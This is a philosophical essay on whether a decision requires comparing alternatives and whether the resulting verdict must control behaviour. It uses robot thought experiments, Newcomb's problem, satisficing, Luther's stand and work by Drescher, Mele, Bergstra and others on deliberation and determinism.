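# Whether a decision must compare alternatives and control behaviour, and what this means for AI agency

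## What is meant by a decision, and the cases that test the definition

A decision, in the ordinary sense, is a choice of one course of action from several. Economics, law, psychology and engineering all rely on the idea, yet exact definitions are scarce. Eilon (1969) opened *What is a Decision?* by complaining that most books on management and decision theory did not define "decision". Powell (2026), in *What is a decision?*, looked for definitions after a career spent on decision algorithms and was surprised to find so few attempts to define the term.

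On one common definition, which is stricter than the ordinary sense, a system decides only if it represents several courses of action, compares what would follow from each, and acts on the result. This definition combines two requirements. The *comparison requirement* is that a decision must involve evaluating at least two options against each other, one of which may be doing nothing. The *control requirement* is that the result of the evaluation must bring about or settle the behaviour. Writers tend to state the two together, but they exclude different cases. A sneeze fails the definition because no options are compared, whereas a man who agonises for a week and then does what he would have done anyway fails it because his comparison did not settle what he did.

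Both claims depend on a few terms. An *option* is a course of action that a system represents as one it could take, so a road that is open but missing from a driver's map is not an option for that driver. *Foundations of Decision Analysis*, a textbook by Howard and Abbas, adds that an alternative must be completely under the decider's control, so applying for a job at a given company can be an alternative but getting the job cannot. *Evaluation* means working out how good an option is from what would follow if the system took it, which requires a standard such as time or money. The *verdict* is the option that an evaluation ranks first or selects, before anyone acts on it. A *policy* is a rule or function that gives an action for each situation, however the system computes it.

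*Agent* is the loosest of these words. Engineers use it for almost anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. Many philosophers require more, such as acting for reasons, and some would say that an agent must be able to decide. The engineers' broad sense is the safer starting point because it leaves open whether a given agent decides anything.

### Four robots at a fork

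A delivery robot comes to a fork where both roads lead to the same address. Route A takes 10 minutes, with a 0.3 chance of a hold-up that adds 20 more. Route B always takes 14. The expected time for A is 10 + 0.3 × 20 = 16 minutes, so B is better by expected time, but it might not be by another standard. A is four minutes faster on seven days in ten, and if the customer needs the parcel within 12 minutes, only A can arrive in time.

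Now take four robots, with a painted marker on the ground that points to B.

- Robot 1 follows the marker. Nothing in its controller represents either route.
- Robot 2 looks up the fork in a stored table and finds the entry "B".
- Robot 3 works out both expected times and drives down the road with the smaller one. (The computer scientist Gary Drescher's name for a device of roughly this kind is a "choice machine".)
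- Robot 4 does the same calculation and writes "B" in a log, but the log has no connection to the wheels, which follow the marker.

All four robots turn onto B and arrive after 14 minutes, and someone who saw only that trip could not tell them apart. Suppose all four then receive a traffic report that gives the chance of a hold-up as 0.1. The expected time for A drops to 12 minutes, and the robots no longer all take the same route.

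| Robot | Does it compare options at the fork? | Does its own evaluation settle the route? | Route after the traffic report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, painted marker | No | No | B |
| 2, stored table | No | No | B, unless the table has an entry for the new figure |
| 3, comparison drives the wheels | Yes | Yes | A |
| 4, comparison goes to a log | Yes | No | B, with "A" in the log |

Robot 3 meets both requirements and Robot 1 meets neither. Robot 4 meets the comparison requirement but not the control requirement. Its log and its route agreed before the traffic report, but only by luck. We can find out whether a verdict controls behaviour only by changing the verdict and seeing whether the behaviour changes with it. Causal measures of control are based on this idea.

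Robot 2 is the awkward case because somebody filled in its table. If an engineer worked out the expected times and typed in "B", a comparison did determine where the robot goes, but the engineer made that comparison, perhaps months earlier. If the engineer tossed a coin, no comparison ever took place, yet the robot's circuits could be identical in both cases. Read strictly, both requirements exclude Robot 2, because no evaluation happens in it. A more lenient reader might count an evaluation made by the engineer as meeting the control requirement. A table with an entry for every possible chance of a hold-up would give Robot 2 the same policy as Robot 3, so both would take the same road in every situation. The comparison requirement must therefore concern how an action comes about, and no list of actions, however long, can show by itself that a system meets it.

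A small change to Robot 3 produces a clean case of control without comparison, which none of the four provides. The modified robot evaluates routes one at a time, in alphabetical order, and takes the first with an expected time under 20 minutes. It calculates 16 minutes for A and takes that route without calculating a time for B. Its evaluation controls what it does, even though it has evaluated only one option. Herbert Simon, the economist and psychologist, called this satisficing, and people often do it, for example when they rent the first acceptable flat they find.

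The robot does compare two numbers, 16 minutes and 20, but it does not compare options, because the 20-minute limit is a standard rather than something the robot could do. The same arithmetic would be a comparison of options if the 20 minutes stood for a real alternative, such as handing the parcel to a human courier who always takes that long, and the robot represented it as such. A threshold can be hard to distinguish from an unstated second option, and much of the argument over the comparison requirement is about where to draw the line.

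### Rival definitions

Psychologists commonly define decision-making as selecting a belief or a course of action from several possible ones, whether or not the choice prompts action. Robot 4 makes a decision under this definition, which does not require decisions to control behaviour. It is less clear whether the definition requires comparison, since a system can select among options without evaluating them. Some psychologists deliberately keep the definition broad enough to cover fast, habitual responses.

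An older account in management theory is stricter about comparison. Harald Ofstad, whose 1961 definition Powell reproduces, held that to decide is to judge what one ought to do after deliberating on alternative courses of action. Eilon described a process that begins with information and analysis and ends in a "resolution", the selection of one alternative from several. This is close to the comparison requirement, but it does not include control of behaviour.

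Philosophers often place the decision between thinking and acting. The summary of the topic at PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, treats making a decision as a way of forming an intention, and as something that seems to be a mental action in its own right. A clerk who makes up her mind on Monday to resign on Friday has then decided by Monday, even if a bus hits her on Thursday and stops her from resigning. A sensible control requirement should therefore demand only that the verdict settle what the system sets out to do, whether or not the system succeeds.

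Decision analysts, who advise people and companies on hard choices, put the moment of decision later. In 1966 Ronald Howard defined a decision as "an irrevocable allocation of resources". Howard and Abbas hold that neither thinking about something nor mentally committing to it is a decision. On their account, someone who announces that he has decided to diet has made no decision until he doesn't order his usual dessert. An angry letter of resignation becomes a decision when its writer presses "send", because after that he can't change his mind without some loss. Spetzler, Winter and Meyer (2016), in *Decision Quality*, likewise hold that a clear intention is not yet a decision.

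Irrevocability is similar to the control requirement but is a different condition. Robot 3's verdict controls its wheels from the first metre, when the robot could still back up and take the other road. Powell points out that the 1966 wording also doesn't mention alternatives; Howard's later version adds that a decision is a choice between two or more of them. Under the 1966 wording alone, Robot 1 would make a decision at the fork, because it commits time and battery charge to one road.

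Powell objects that requiring decisions to be irrevocable rules out planning. Google Maps considers many paths and picks one, but the path may change with the traffic, so Howard's definition seems to exclude it. Another textbook definition, which requires neither irrevocability nor alternatives, would instead apply to the driver who simply follows the recommended path. The app compares the routes and the driver moves the car, possibly without comparing any. Together, the app and driver look a lot like Robot 3, so whether a system meets the two requirements can depend on where one draws its boundary.

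His own definition of a decision is "information we control". He starts from what we know at a given time and divides whatever changes that knowledge into information we control and information that arrives from outside. A decision is then separate from the process that produced it and from anything done to carry it out. He calls the process a policy, meaning any method for making decisions, and sorts policies into four classes. The simplest class, which includes lookup tables, maps the available information to an action without optimisation. The other three optimise over an adjusted model of the problem, over estimates of the value of ending up in a given state, or over a plan that looks ahead. A chess player uses a lookup table in the opening ("in this position, play this move") and looks ahead later in the game, and on this view the moves are decisions in both phases.

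So Robots 1, 2 and 3 all produce decisions, and Robot 4's log entry is presumably one too, though it was never carried out. Powell also lists a language model's identification of the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word) as a type of decision. This broad definition suits his purpose, which is to help people notice what they could change. On a tour of an Amazon warehouse, he treated everything changeable as the result of a decision. The definition is much less suited to the question of machine agency, because if following a painted marker is a policy that produces decisions, the word "decision" no longer distinguishes Robot 1 from Robot 3, and we would need a new word for the difference.

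### Reflex, habit, drift and idle deliberation

A *reflex* is a response that a stimulus triggers under a fixed rule, with no evaluation of what would follow. Howard and Abbas give the example of crying after cutting an onion, which they class with riding a bicycle as action without thought. But the cyclist learned the skill and may well have compared cycling with taking the bus that morning, whereas the onion causes tears without any judgement about whether crying would help.

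A *habit* is a learned response that persists after its outcome has lost its value. For example, a commuter whose firm has moved across town may still take the old motorway exit, though he has no wish to reach the old building. He may have compared several routes years earlier, in which case the habit resembles Robot 2's table in that it stores a verdict, though the reasons for that verdict no longer hold. Powell would count the wrong turn as a decision, since he thinks people often decide without realising it when they follow a policy through force of habit. It is not a decision under the comparison requirement, because the commuter evaluated nothing at the exit.

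*Drift* means ending up on a course of action through small steps or inaction, without having evaluated it as an option. The idea owes a lot to the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit. Her paper *Opting* (1984/85), which she later developed into *Big Decisions* (2006), compares decision theory to Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but fails for very small and very large ones. In her "small" decisions, the chooser is strictly indifferent between the options, as when someone holds out a bowl of identical sweets. She calls this picking, as opposed to choosing. Robot 3 would face such a decision if the chance of a hold-up were exactly 0.2, because both routes would then have an expected time of 14 minutes. It would have compared its options without finding a better one, so something else, perhaps the order of the routes in memory, would have to determine which it took.

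Ullmann-Margalit puts *opting* at the large end of the range of decisions, and defines it as a choice that transforms a person's beliefs and values and that the person cannot take back. The person also remains aware of the life they rejected. To opt, a person must believe that they have a genuine choice between at least two viable alternatives, and that the choice is transforming and irrevocable. A person who feels compelled and sees no alternative is instead *converting*. Ullmann-Margalit does not count converting as a decision, which fits the requirement that a decision must involve comparing alternatives.

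A drifter knows that he is making decisions but never sees that any of them is big. It becomes clear only in retrospect that together they fixed the shape of his life. For evidence she relies on the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann, who in 1977 collected observational reports of people who had become locked into a career or a marriage through a series of small commitments, without ever making a definite decision about it. A couple might share a flat to save rent, then buy a car together, then a house. Each step may meet both requirements, but the marriage-like life they end up with meets neither if they never evaluated it as an option. Whether drifters decide therefore depends on which course of action is in question.

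Small steps alone do not amount to drift. Ullmann-Margalit describes people who deliberately break up a large choice, for example by living together for a while to get a sense of what marriage would be like. They keep the large option in mind throughout.

Inaction raises the same problem in a simpler form. Howard and Abbas describe a diner who keeps asking the waiter for a few more minutes until the kitchen closes. They hold that doing nothing is always an alternative, and that the diner chose it. That conclusion seems hasty if an option is something a system represents. A diner who weighed the fish against going without dinner, and kept stalling, arguably did choose. If he only ever weighed the fish against the lamb, he went hungry without choosing to.

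*Idle deliberation* is an evaluation of options that has no effect on what the system does. Robot 4 is the pure case. A human approximation, again from Howard and Abbas, is the party guest who eats peanuts by the handful while saying that he knows he will regret it tomorrow. He has compared continuing with stopping and concluded that he should stop, but he keeps eating. Howard and Abbas explain this as a struggle between a deliberative system and an emotional one. That is a weaker claim than idleness, because the deliberative system can lose and still affect what he does. He may eat fewer peanuts than he would have without the remark, or leave the table sooner. Robot 4's wiring diagram is enough to show that its log has no effect on its behaviour, but to show the same of the guest's deliberation, we would need to know what he would have eaten if he had never thought about it, and we can't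 learn that by watching him at the party.

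## Philosophical arguments on whether alternatives must be compared

The party guest has at least compared eating peanuts with stopping, so he meets the comparison requirement whether or not he then stops. Philosophers often describe deciding in these terms. McCall (1987), in *Decision*, thought that the ability to weigh courses of action and then decide on one sets people, and perhaps the higher animals, apart from other creatures. But having this ability does not show that people must weigh options in order to decide.

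### Choosing when nothing could go otherwise

Gary Drescher would call Robot 3 a choice machine, and he goes further by identifying choosing with a kind of comparison. In his talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* (2009), he imagines a virtual world whose program fixes how it starts and how each moment follows from the one before, so nothing in it could happen differently. An agent in this world stands between some fruit and a cliff. It works out that it would get the fruit if it moved one way and fall if it moved the other. It values the fruit and wants to avoid the fall, so it goes for the fruit. For Drescher, choosing is just selecting an action by how desirable things would be if the agent took it. He thinks people do more or less the same.

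A *situation-action machine*, by contrast, applies rules of the form "in situation X, do A". Robots 1 and 2 are machines of this kind. The philosopher Daniel Dennett borrowed Drescher's distinction and explained it in an interview, Reason's *Pulling Our Own Strings*. He compared the situation-action machine to someone who carries a list in his wallet, looks at it when something important comes up, and does whatever he finds there without knowing why. A choice machine works out what would happen if it did one thing or another, and chooses by how much it values each outcome. Dennett thinks this makes it much freer, because its values and its knowledge determine what it does. If the fruit went rotten, the choice machine would only have to learn that fact, whereas somebody would have to rewrite the list. (The man with the wallet may still have made a decision on the day he resolved to live by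 his list.)

Drescher rejects the objection that the agent by the cliff never had a choice because its program had already fixed which way it would go. By the same reasoning, he replies, a computer never adds up a column of numbers, because the total was fixed in advance too. The agent still makes a choice, just as the computer still does the addition. It is also useful for the agent to think about a move it will never make, because thinking about the fall keeps it away from the cliff. Dennett similarly separates determinism from fatalism, the idea that something will happen no matter what anyone does. A person who sees a baseball coming and ducks has avoided it, even if it was physically determined long ago that he would see it.

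The reply seems right about whether choosing takes place, but it does not settle whether the chooser is free. Some philosophers hold that an action is free only if the past and the laws of nature leave at least two options open. Drescher's agent does not meet this requirement, because it represents two options but only one of them is physically open.

The comparison requirement concerns the options an agent represents, whether or not they are actually available. Suppose a bridge on Route A collapsed an hour ago and Robot 3 has not been informed. It compares the two expected times as before and takes Route B. Route A was impassable, but the robot went through the same steps as it would have with the bridge standing, so if it would have made a decision in that case, it made one in this case too. *Free Will Lexicon*, a set of definitions by Haggard, Mele and colleagues written to guide applicants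 for research grants, allows for such cases when it states that agents choose among "options or apparent options". One can therefore accept the comparison requirement without taking a side in the dispute about determinism.

Drescher's example gives good grounds for thinking that comparing alternatives can be enough for choosing, but weaker grounds for thinking that choosing requires it. He argues that a designer who wanted agents to achieve their goals would build them to choose, because a choosing agent does better than one that acts at random or resigns itself to fate. A stronger competitor is a situation-action machine with well-made rules, which might do just as well in familiar surroundings, and faster. Usefulness alone therefore can't rule it out as a decider. The case for requiring comparison rests mainly on the thought that something is missing when a man follows the list in his wallet.

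Drescher also admits that he has no full theory of what "would be the case if" means, and different readings can produce different verdicts. In Newcomb's problem, a player may take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box containing $1,000. A predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the player would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. If we let the prediction vary with the action, taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 on average, and taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. If we hold the contents of the closed box fixed, taking both is better by $1,000 whatever is inside. Drescher favours taking one box. People who take both have still compared the same two options, and it would be strange to say that they hadn't decided. So the requirement need not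 specify how a system works out what would follow from an option, only that it does so for more than one.

### The only option, and the first good one

Suppose Anna's former employer calls to offer her old job back to her. She thinks about the pay, the commute and her former colleagues, but not about any other job, and says yes. It would be odd to deny that she made a decision.

The natural reply is that Anna had two options, going back and not going back. Ullmann-Margalit allows for this in her account of opting, where she distinguishes choosing between two new lives from choosing between one new life and the present one. Whether Anna compared the two options depends on how she thought about the job. If the commute counted against it because it would take away the free evenings she has now, her evaluation already included her present life.

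In *Informatics Perspectives on Decision Taking*, the computer scientist Jan Bergstra (2011) sees no need to assume that a decision ends a period of deliberation in which somebody compares several possible outcomes. He suggests that the only alternative considered may have been to make no decision on the matter at the time. This differs from saying no, since Anna could also have left the offer unanswered until it lapsed. Bergstra presents this as a reason to drop the usual requirement of comparison, but a weaker requirement remains, because his decider has still considered leaving the matter undecided. He also holds that a phase of indecision, however short, comes before every decision.

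Without even that alternative, there seems to be nothing left to decide. A man who comes home and unlocks his front door does so intentionally, but Haggard and colleagues say that people typically do not choose to perform such routine actions, partly because they are not uncertain about what to do. The lack of uncertainty can't be the whole explanation, though, because in another of their examples, hungry people may be said to choose their favourite meal over a banana for dinner although they were never in any doubt. They are as certain as the man at his door, but they differ from him in having an alternative to reject.

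Satisficing is a harder case, because a satisficer may look at several options without comparing them with each other. Herbert Simon argued that people rarely have the time or information to find the best option, so they use an *aspiration level*, a standard for what is good enough, and stop at the first option that meets it. The level can rise when good options are easy to find and fall when the search takes a long time.

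Sometimes a comparison is hidden in the aspiration level. Take a renter who scores flats from 0 to 100, and suppose that the scores on the market are spread evenly over that range and that each viewing costs her effort worth 2 points. If she could settle for a flat that scores *r*, one more viewing would turn up something better with probability (100 − *r*)/100, and the improvement would average (100 − *r*)/2. The expected gain from another viewing is the product of the two:

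(100 − *r*)² / 200

Looking further is worthwhile as long as this gain is more than the cost of 2. They are equal when (100 − *r*)² = 400, which gives *r* = 80. This is also the score, net of effort, that she can expect if she keeps searching. A renter who has done this calculation and takes the first flat that scores 80 or more has therefore compared it with continuing to search. Her brother, who uses the same cut-off because 80 sounds like a good mark, would rent the same flat after the same number of viewings without having made that comparison.

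The brother probably did decide, since few people are as simple as that description of him. As he stands in the kitchen, he knows that he could say no and see another flat tomorrow, so he is judging whether to take this flat or move on. The modified Robot 3 takes the first route under 20 minutes. If a route fails the test, the program moves to the next one, but nothing in the robot represents moving on as something it could do. Under the comparison requirement, the robot therefore evaluates a route without deciding between courses of action. Some readers will find the requirement too strict, since the evaluation does control the wheels. But I think its only drawback is that we can't use the word "decision" for systems that check whether an option is good enough without comparing it with doing something else.

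Ordinary deliberation may well be closer to satisficing than to ranking. Shepherd (2014), in *Deciding as Intentional Action*, suggests that someone who sets out to decide is committed to stop deliberating at some point, typically when they recognise good enough reasons. If he is right, a requirement to rank every option would exclude a large share of human decisions.

### Identical sweets and Luther's stand

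Someone taking a sweet from a bowl of identical sweets compares them but finds none better than the others. Ullmann-Margalit and the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser described such cases of picking in their 1977 paper "Picking and Choosing". In *Picking vs. Choosing*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein quotes their definition, under which people choose when differences in their preferences determine which alternative they take. Leibniz had already held that no one can choose between absolutely indifferent things, because a choice must have some reason.

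In the story of Buridan's ass, the animal dies between a bundle of hay and a pail of water because it has no reason to go to one first. According to *Random Choices*, people escape this fate because they can choose at random. In *The Concept of Picking*, Stone holds that when reasons don't single out one option, the agent has to rely on a causal process unrelated to reasons. He distinguishes this from tossing a coin, which is a formal lottery, and from acting on a hunch.

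Whether the picker decides depends on which options we ask about. In Ullmann-Margalit's example, the person may take only one sweet and prefers one sweet to none. The person therefore takes a sweet for a reason, but has no reason to take that particular sweet rather than its neighbour. Buridan's ass likewise has a good reason not to stand still. A picker meets the comparison requirement if the requirement allows ties.

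*Choosing, Picking, and Reason to Choose* (2025) concerns hard cases, in which each option has reasons in its favour but comparing those reasons doesn't settle which option to choose. A talented student torn between music and physics might be in this position. If the two careers were exactly tied, a slightly higher salary in physics would break the tie. Often it doesn't, which suggests that the careers are neither equally good nor ranked one above the other. The student can still decide, even if comparing them at length gives her no ranking to act on.

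Martin Luther's refusal to recant looks like a decision without an alternative. In 1521 an assembly of the Holy Roman Empire at Worms demanded that he take back his writings. According to tradition, he answered "Here I stand, I can do no other", though he may never have said it. Taken literally, the words mean that he had no second option, but most people would still call his refusal a decision. The philosopher Christian List draws on the case in his work on agency.

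Luther knew what recanting was, since the assembly had asked him to do it and he had requested time to think before he answered. So "can" is most naturally read as expressing the strength of his verdict. He had considered recanting and found the reasons against it so strong that he could not bring himself to do it. Recanting was still an alternative despite his certainty, just as the banana was for the diner.

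A defender of Luther's literal words might reply that he never weighed the consequences of recanting, because his conscience ruled it out. Drescher's formula still applies, because it refers to what would be the case if the agent took the action. If Luther recanted, he would have betrayed his conscience, and he could reject the option on that ground alone.

On another reading, Luther did not decide, because he was one of Ullmann-Margalit's converts, who see no viable alternative. She stresses that an observer may be unable to tell a convert from an opter, because the difference lies in how the person sees the situation. Heinrich Heine and Gustav Mahler changed their religion to remove an obstacle to their careers, and she thinks such formal conversions can be ordinary decisions. She also speculates that people sometimes escape a big choice by directing their thoughts until one alternative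 seems inevitable. We can't know whether Luther did this, but on either reading he is not an example of someone who decided without representing an alternative.

### Deciding as settling the matter

Alfred Mele's account of deciding mentions neither options nor comparison. In *Deciding*, Mele (2021) describes a decision as a momentary mental act of forming an intention. Someone who intends to do something is at least temporarily settled on doing it, so deciding takes a person from being unsettled to being settled. Deliberation may lead up to that act but is not part of it.

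Mele's account, unlike Drescher's, explains how a patient can compare surgery with tablets, conclude that surgery is better, and still not have decided to have it. More comparison won't help her, because she already knows which option she thinks is better. The account also explains how the music student gets out of her difficulty by forming an intention, which settles the matter even though her reasons did not.

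Mele distinguishes actively forming an intention from passively acquiring one. A man at his front door, for example, acquires the intention to unlock it without deciding to. Shepherd notes that the same can happen after long deliberation, when a judgement about what is best ends a person's uncertainty and the intention simply follows. On Mele's view, a person can therefore compare options and act on the resulting judgement without ever deciding, though Drescher would say that this person had chosen.

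The two accounts disagree less about whether a decision needs an alternative. Mele argues that deliberation arises from uncertainty about what to do, and an agent who is uncertain whether to do something normally has at least two options in mind, doing it and not doing it. One of Shepherd's examples is the basketball player Magic Johnson, who had an open shot near the end of a 1987 final but decided not to take it, because he was a bit far from the basket and six seconds remained. He had hardly any time to rank his options, but he had both shooting and holding the ball in mind.

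A real counterexample would be someone who is unsettled about whether to jump into a lake and forms the intention to jump without considering anything for or against it. Mele's definition seems to count this as a decision, but the comparison requirement excludes it. Some whims may be like this, but most probably aren't, since a person who jumps on a whim usually expects it to be more fun than staying dry.

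### Definitions that ask for more

Bergstra and the philosopher Hasan Çağatay would both deny that Robot 3 makes decisions, for reasons unrelated to how well it compares routes.

Bergstra (2012) argues in *Decision Taking versus Action Determination* that an agent takes a decision only if it acts in a specified role, with explicit intentions and an expectation of how the decision will serve them. The act must also produce a "decision outcome", a tangible piece of information that others may put into effect. Signing a contract to buy a second-hand car meets these conditions, but selecting from a menu does not. If a committee picks the best of several candidates for a job and a higher body then appoints that candidate, the committee has made a choice and the higher body takes the decision, even though the higher body does not choose among candidates.

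He uses the term *action determination* for working out what to do and doing it straight away, as drivers do when a traffic light turns red and they must stop or carry on. In 2011 he distinguished it from choice because it involves no ready-made menu, but in 2012 he described it as choosing from a menu of actions. It doesn't count as decision taking under either description, because it produces no separate outcome for others to act on.

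Bergstra accepts that, on his account, animals cannot take decisions and software agents choose without deciding, though he considers decision taking an advanced feature that artificial agents could have. He concedes that these positions need a "sufficiently exotic" definition. In another paper, *Decision Taking as a Service* (2011), he adds that most decisions are not choices and that a guess cannot be a decision, although a decision may rest on a choice made by guessing.

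Bergstra's definition suits organisations well. If civil servants compare six sites for a power station and a minister signs the permit after reading only their recommendation, the minister decides without comparing the sites herself. We hold her responsible, and the builders start work because she signed. But the definition fits private resolutions badly. Someone who resolves never to speak to his brother again has decided something important without producing a document or having an official role.

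Even Bergstra's own example involves an alternative. Under his definition, a priest who declares a couple married makes a decision. Bergstra thinks people are reluctant to call it one because the priest seems to have no choice, and he answers that the priest might have declined. If the priest could not even conceive of refusing, it would be much harder to see the ceremony as his decision.

In *What is a Decision: Decisions and Pseudo-Decisions*, Çağatay (2025) argues that a decision must be conscious and have a "world-to-mind direction of fit", meaning that the world is supposed to change to match the mental state. A shopping list has this direction of fit because the shopper fills the trolley to match the list. A till receipt has the opposite direction because it is correct only if it matches what is in the trolley. A jury's finding of guilt is likewise supposed to match the facts, so on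 this view it is not a genuine decision, whereas the judge's sentence can be one.

Çağatay argues that unconscious processes lack essential features of deciding, such as control by the subject and a direct causal connection with the subject's affective dispositions (roughly, tendencies to feel). This is a good reason not to assume that everything people call a decision has something important in common. But we could require control and a link to feeling directly. If an unconscious process had both, this argument would give no reason to exclude it. If no unconscious process has them, that is a finding about minds and not part of the meaning of "decision".

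His account of what decisions do is more helpful here. He holds that a decision narrows down a set of ideas that are epistemically possible (possible for all the person knows). Nobody can narrow down a set with only one member, so a decision seems to require at least two represented ideas, but it does not require the person to rank them.

### How much comparison is enough

In a theory by Franz Dietrich and Christian List that Shepherd describes, an agent's motivating reasons determine a full preference order over the available alternatives, and that order determines what the agent would choose from any set of them. This idealised ranking can model an agent's dispositions well even if it doesn't accurately describe what the agent must do to decide.

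Even finding the best option does not require a full ranking. An agent with ten options can find the best in nine comparisons by checking each option against the best so far. Ranking all ten can take 22. The extra comparisons only put the other nine in order, and it is hard to see why an agent should have to do that before it can decide.

The agent's ranking may also change during deliberation. Dietrich and List themselves note that deliberation can alter the reasons that move a person. Shepherd imagines a man, Dave, who wants whole milk with his cereal but also wants to lose weight. If Dave remembers promising his wife to stop buying whole milk, he has a new reason to buy skimmed. He can decide before or after he remembers, and he doesn't need a finished ranking of everything in the shop at either point.

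Only the weaker version of the requirement therefore survives. To decide, a system must evaluate an option against at least one other option that it represents, which may be doing nothing, refusing or continuing to look. Neither option has to come out clearly better, and the system need not have been physically able to take the one it rejected. Decisions made on a whim, without any evaluation, may be an exception, and someone who accepts Mele's definition as it stands will think that even this version is too demanding.

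Others will think the requirement is too weak, because a few lines of code can calculate a number for each of two actions and select the action with the higher number. Requiring more comparison would not answer this objection, since a program that ranks a million routes only does more of what Robot 3 does with two. Anyone who doubts that Robot 3 decides will also doubt that the larger program does.

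## Philosophical arguments on whether deliberation must control the act

Someone who weighs two options normally assumes that the weighing will affect what she does. If she learned that she would do the same thing whatever she concluded, she would have little reason to keep deliberating. Philosophers have studied this assumption mainly while arguing about whether people who believe in determinism can deliberate rationally. That argument concerns what deliberators must believe, but it has also produced good test cases for the control requirement.

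### Two doors, one of them locked

Peter van Inwagen holds that anyone who deliberates about whether to do A or B shows that he believes he can do either. *On the Compatibility of Rational Deliberation and Determinism* (Caruso, 2020) quotes his example of a man in a room with two doors. The man believes that one door is unlocked and the other is locked and impassable, but has no idea which is which. Van Inwagen asks us to imagine him deliberating about which door to leave by. Dana Nelkin comments that the man could deliberate about which handle to jiggle, but apparently not about which door to open.

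Van Inwagen's explanation is that the man doesn't believe both exits are open to him. This is awkward for determinists who think all their options but one are closed, because they don't know in advance which one is open either. Derk Pereboom explains the case differently. He agrees that a rational deliberator must regard her options as open, but only in the sense that she is not certain which she will take and sees no conflict between any of them and what she treats as settled. The man in the room meets that condition, but he lacks a belief in *deliberative efficacy*, the belief that if deliberating led him to judge one option best, then under normal conditions he would take it on that basis, and likewise for the other option. He knows this is false for one of the doors.

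A determinist can believe in deliberative efficacy. Caruso, a determinist, describes deliberating about what to wear one morning. He thought that causes beyond his control determined which shirt he would pick, but he could still believe that he would put on whichever shirt he judged best. Nelkin's own condition requires that deliberation be able to explain why one thing happened rather than another, for example why a diner ordered a starter rather than a salad. The man's deliberation can't explain why one door opened rather than the other, since only one could open.

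In *Sceptical Deliberations*, Chevarie-Cossette (2020) argues that belief in efficacy is not enough. He compares Beau, who is choosing between two films although he knows that one of them is no longer showing, with Skye, who is choosing between a run and a swim and believes that people only ever have one real option. If Skye decides to swim, then until she concludes that she will swim, she has decided on something she believes may well be impossible. Chevarie-Cossette counts this as a small irrationality, and as a larger one if she doubts for a week that she will keep to her decision. But he accepts that Skye is more rational than Beau, and the obvious explanation is efficacy. Skye will swim if she decides to, whereas Beau may choose a film he can't see.

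Chevarie-Cossette is more persuasive when he argues that Pereboom requires too much of deliberators. A man walking to work may choose Oxford Street without any belief about whether it is blocked. He assumes for practical purposes that it isn't. Chevarie-Cossette therefore suggests requiring only that a deliberator not believe her decision would be ineffective. A member of a film jury fails this test if she thinks she will vote on impulse for the first film on the list whatever she decides.

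### When the belief and the facts come apart

These conditions concern beliefs, which can be false. In the textbook chapter *The Powers of Rational Beings*, van Inwagen (2009) describes John, who is deliberating about whether to leave a room and doesn't know that the door is locked. John can still deliberate rationally. If he decides to stay because he likes the company, he stays in his chair because of that decision, but if he decides to leave, he gets only as far as the door. The opposite mistake is also possible, since a man who has broken every resolution he ever made may expect to break the next one and then keep it.

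Nelkin once defended an argument that would partly close this gap. Her dissertation, *Rational Deliberation and the Sense of Freedom* (1995), argues that rational deliberators have a sense of freedom because they are rational deliberators, and that they are therefore free. In a passage from her later book, reproduced on the website The Information Philosopher, she contrasts this sense with visual illusions, which we can attribute to how human eyes and brains work. The sense of freedom is harder to dismiss as a product of human biology because it comes with being a rational deliberator of any kind. Even if she is right, the argument supports only a general claim about deliberators and cannot show that John's deliberation will get him through the door. Whether an evaluation controls behaviour depends on how the system works, and a robot with no beliefs about its own deliberation could meet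 the control requirement.

A case in Yishai Cohen's *Deliberating in the presence of manipulation* shows how far the belief and the fact can differ. Betty must press one of two buttons. The left gives her $1,000, and the right gives the same sum to Oxfam. She believes that neuroscientists have tossed a coin and will briefly make her either more or less egoistic while she deliberates. They won't change her judgement about which button she has most reason to press. But whatever she judges, she will press left if they make her more egoistic and right if they make her less egoistic. She doesn't know which they will do.

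Cohen argues that Betty cannot rationally deliberate about the buttons, although she satisfies all the conditions that Pereboom, Nelkin and others have proposed. She can satisfy Pereboom's because it refers only to "normal conditions", and hers are not normal. Pereboom has a good reason to include the phrase, since a rational deliberator need not believe that she will certainly act on her judgement. A millionaire, for example, can deliberate about how much to give to charity while admitting that she may give less than she ought. But the phrase also allows someone to meet the condition with a belief about how deliberation usually works, even if she lacks that belief about the present occasion. The control requirement would have the same weakness if it demanded only that verdicts *normally* settle what a system does.

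Cohen then changes the story in steps. The neuroscientists programme Betty at birth, then her community's training practices shape her, and finally ordinary causes determine what she does. He sees no relevant difference between these cases, and concludes that determinists can't rationally deliberate at all. He supports this with the principle that we can't deliberate about an outcome if someone else's action is enough to fix it and we can't influence that action. For instance, a man watching billiards on television can't deliberate about which ball will go into the pocket.

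The billiards case is a poor guide to the others, though, because the viewer's thoughts play no part in how the cue moves the ball. If a person's upbringing causes her to value charity, and she then works out that Oxfam needs the money more than she does and presses the right button, her deliberation is one of the steps by which her upbringing has its effect. An earlier cause, such as a childhood or prior brain activity, doesn't take control away merely by coming before deliberation, but it does if it bypasses the verdict, as the neuroscientists' influence bypasses Betty's judgement in the original story.

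### Decisions that nobody carries out

A verdict may also fail to produce an act for more ordinary reasons, as when a bus stopped the clerk from resigning. Mullen (2018), in *Options for Decision Theory*, separates the decision from the attempt and from the outward act. In his example, Mary straps down Benny's right arm without his knowledge and tells him to raise it. Benny forms the intention, the nerves to his arm fire and the muscles tense, but the arm doesn't move. On an account that Mullen takes from Frederick Adams and Alfred Mele, the nerve firings and muscle contractions are Benny's attempt to raise his arm. If paralysis kept the nerves from firing, he might not make an attempt, but he could still have decided to raise his arm.

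Chevarie-Cossette points out that decisions would not be certain to control behaviour even if people only ever decided to try, because someone who has decided to try to run can still fall asleep or forget before trying. The idea that people only decide to try is similar to the Stoics' view that walking is located in the soul.

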